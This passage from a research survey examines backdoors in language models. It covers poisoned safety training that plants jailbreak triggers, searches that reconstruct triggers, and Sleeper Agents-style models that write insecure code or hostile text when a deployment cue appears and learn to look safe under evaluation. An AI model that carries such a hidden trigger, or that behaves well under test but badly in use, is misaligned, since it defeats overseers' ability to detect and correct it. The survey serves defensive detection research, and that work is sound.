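One reason for the failure is that the planted triggers were usually not the strings that best forced the target output. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it mostly moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. Only about 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller final model, and 5.5% in the practice model, were local optima, from which GCG found no improvement. A search for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger even if it starts there.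 Trigger inversion had a similar problem in two face-recognition models, where it found patterns much smaller than the planted ones.

These results have the same gap as the targeted attacks on image classifiers. Entrants had the original Pythia models, but neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report how easily the same search makes those models produce the same outputs. If it works equally well on them, the strings are ordinary adversarial prompts and have little to do with the backdoor. The effect of model size is also unresolved. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difference between REASR and recall grows with the number of parameters, but leaves this for future work.

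### Jailbreak backdoors

A second competition used triggers that work on any request. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned the safety training of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. This training rewards a model for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. In the poisoned examples, they added a secret string after a harmful request and marked the harmful answer as the better one, using a different string for each model. The poisoning rate was 25%.

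For each model, entrants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model, trained without poisoning, scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table gives average scores, and those for random strings come from a smaller set of requests than the rest.

| Model | No added string | Random strings | Best string found | Planted trigger |
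|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.3 | −7.5 |

Summed over the five models, requests with no added string scored 12.0, those with the planted triggers scored −37.7, and the best of 12 entries scored −33.4. The best entry lowered the score by about 91% as much as the planted triggers did. The third-best entry lowered it only to −20.4.

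Unlike in the earlier challenge, some entrants came very close to the planted triggers. One found model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for its last character. But the string that outscored model 4's planted trigger shared no token with it, which makes it a good candidate for an alternative trigger. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted backdoors are a strong upper bound on undesired behaviour. That doesn't hold for model 4, and a dozen entries can't establish it for the other models.

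The two best teams compared the five models and looked for the tokens whose internal representations differed most, because poisoning had changed the trigger's tokens more than others. A defender with a single suspect model can't do this. The high poisoning rate probably helped the entrants too, and a real defender may not have that advantage, since Rando and colleagues note that a rate of 5% is enough for the attack to succeed.

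The competition included no unpoisoned model. GCG was designed to jailbreak ordinary safety-trained models, so some of the successful strings may exploit weaknesses that an unpoisoned copy would share.

### Do planted triggers withstand more disturbance?

Triggered images take more PGD steps to change than clean ones. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on the five jailbreak models. They altered the planted triggers and the entrants' strings, either by appending a harmless instruction or by changing capitalization and adding punctuation, and measured how much the harmfulness score changed.

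In all five models, the score changed less for planted triggers than for the other strings, both with appended instructions and with small edits. With appended instructions, it changed by 5–73% for planted triggers, while the average change for the other strings ranged from 28% to 141% across the models. Using this difference to identify the planted triggers gave an AUC of 0.90 with appended instructions and 0.84 with small edits.

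However, measuring the change as a percentage favours the planted triggers. A half-point shift is 4% of a score of −12 but 50% of a score of −1, and the planted triggers mostly had the lowest scores. Comparing planted and found strings of equal strength would be fairer. The AUC is also a rough estimate because there were only five planted triggers.

Bhasin and colleagues assume the opposite for another kind of backdoor. In a set of LLaMA-2 7B models whose triggers produce one fixed phrase, they treat a candidate as planted if appending an instruction changes the output a lot. Their full method, which also requires that small edits leave the output unchanged, correctly separated six backdoored models from six clean ones. Resistance to appended text therefore can't identify planted triggers in general, and what it indicates seems to depend on what the backdoor does.

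### Adversarial training after the backdoor is planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and co-authors planted backdoors to imitate a system that behaves well in testing but badly in use. One kind of model repeats a hostile sentence when the prompt contains a marker for deployment. Another writes safe code when the prompt gives one year and inserts security flaws when the prompt gives the next. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training.

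Planted backdoors can survive adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training in some cases taught models to recognize their triggers better, so that they looked safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

This is the reverse of the usual result in image classifiers, where fine-tuning a backdoored model on its own adversarial examples weakens the backdoor. A likely reason is that adversarial images can resemble the trigger, whereas a search of prompts may find only strings that set off the behaviour by accident. In that case, training on good answers to those strings teaches the model to ignore everything except the real trigger. WaNet's extra training on other warps works the same way. The Trojan Detection Challenge organizers also used a form of adversarial training to make the planted triggers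 harder to find.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model alone

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the output it is meant to produce. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner built at Microsoft for this case. It relies on language models memorizing some of their training data. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model when added to ordinary questions.

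The scanner ranks candidate triggers by three effects. The question's tokens draw little information from the trigger's tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would have written without the trigger. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten highest-ranked candidates changes the model's answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, most of which they had poisoned themselves with the two *Sleeper Agents* tasks. Their scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that output a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the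 true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

They also tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger to measure how much of it a model needs, counting how often each subset produced the fixed sentence. In the 270-million-parameter model, a single token did so about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with a partial trigger. The results showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

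This is stronger evidence for alternative triggers than the image experiments gave, because a benign model would not be expected to answer ordinary questions with that sentence. It also shows that part of the trigger has some of the effect of the whole, which the shortcut account of adversarial attacks requires. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger, and their tests mainly cover fixed triggers.

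Phrases close to a trigger don't always activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public LLaMA-2 7B model with the same kind of deployment trigger. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none activated the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying a certain year. Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

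### Does a backdoor make other jailbreaks easier?

An attacker who doesn't know the trigger might still benefit from a backdoor if planting it weakened the model's refusals in general. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark with over 200 experiments on six model architectures, comes closest to addressing this. It reports that even backdoors with a low success rate can greatly raise the success of jailbreaks. If the jailbreak prompt contains the trigger, though, this increase shows only that the backdoor works.

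A fair test would run the same jailbreak search, with the same computing time, on backdoored and benign copies of one model, using harmful requests without the trigger. The benign copies would need the same safety training without the poison, since training a model to prefer harmful answers could weaken its refusals even if the trigger had no effect. No such comparison has turned up in work published up to October 2026.

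Suitable controls exist in work on other questions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained clean models through the same stages as its poisoned ones, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The clean and poisoned models had matching ordinary capabilities at every stage. After the later training stages, the poisoned models gave the planted response in at most 0.06% of their answers to trigger-free test prompts. Running a jailbreak search on such pairs would answer the question, though chance would be hard to rule out with one clean run per size.

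### Which image findings have been tested in text

| Finding in image classifiers | Test in language models |
|---|---|
| Patterns nobody planted can produce the backdoor's output | Yes, but mostly without benign controls |
| An incomplete trigger can activate the backdoor | Yes, from 270 million to 8 billion parameters |
| Planted triggers resist disturbance | Five 7-billion-parameter models, with a measure that favours them |
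| Fine-tuning on adversarial examples weakens a backdoor | Tested, but the backdoors could survive |
| A defender's own triggers can catch adversarial attacks | In text classifiers (DARCY) |
| Benign models have natural backdoors | In text classifiers |
| Untargeted attacks drift toward the backdoor's target class | None found |
| Small weight changes expose a backdoor on clean inputs | None found |

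Defenders have also planted triggers in text generators. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) poisons about 1% of the training data of instruction-following models with the defender's own triggers. These triggers are meant to disable an attacker's backdoor, not to catch adversarial prompts as a trapdoor would.

The drift toward the target class has no exact equivalent when the output is free text. A similar experiment would run an ordinary jailbreak search on backdoored and benign copies of a model and check whether the strings found in the backdoored copy contain more of the trigger's tokens. Several strings in the jailbreak competition contained trigger tokens, but the entrants who found them had searched among the tokens that poisoning had changed most.
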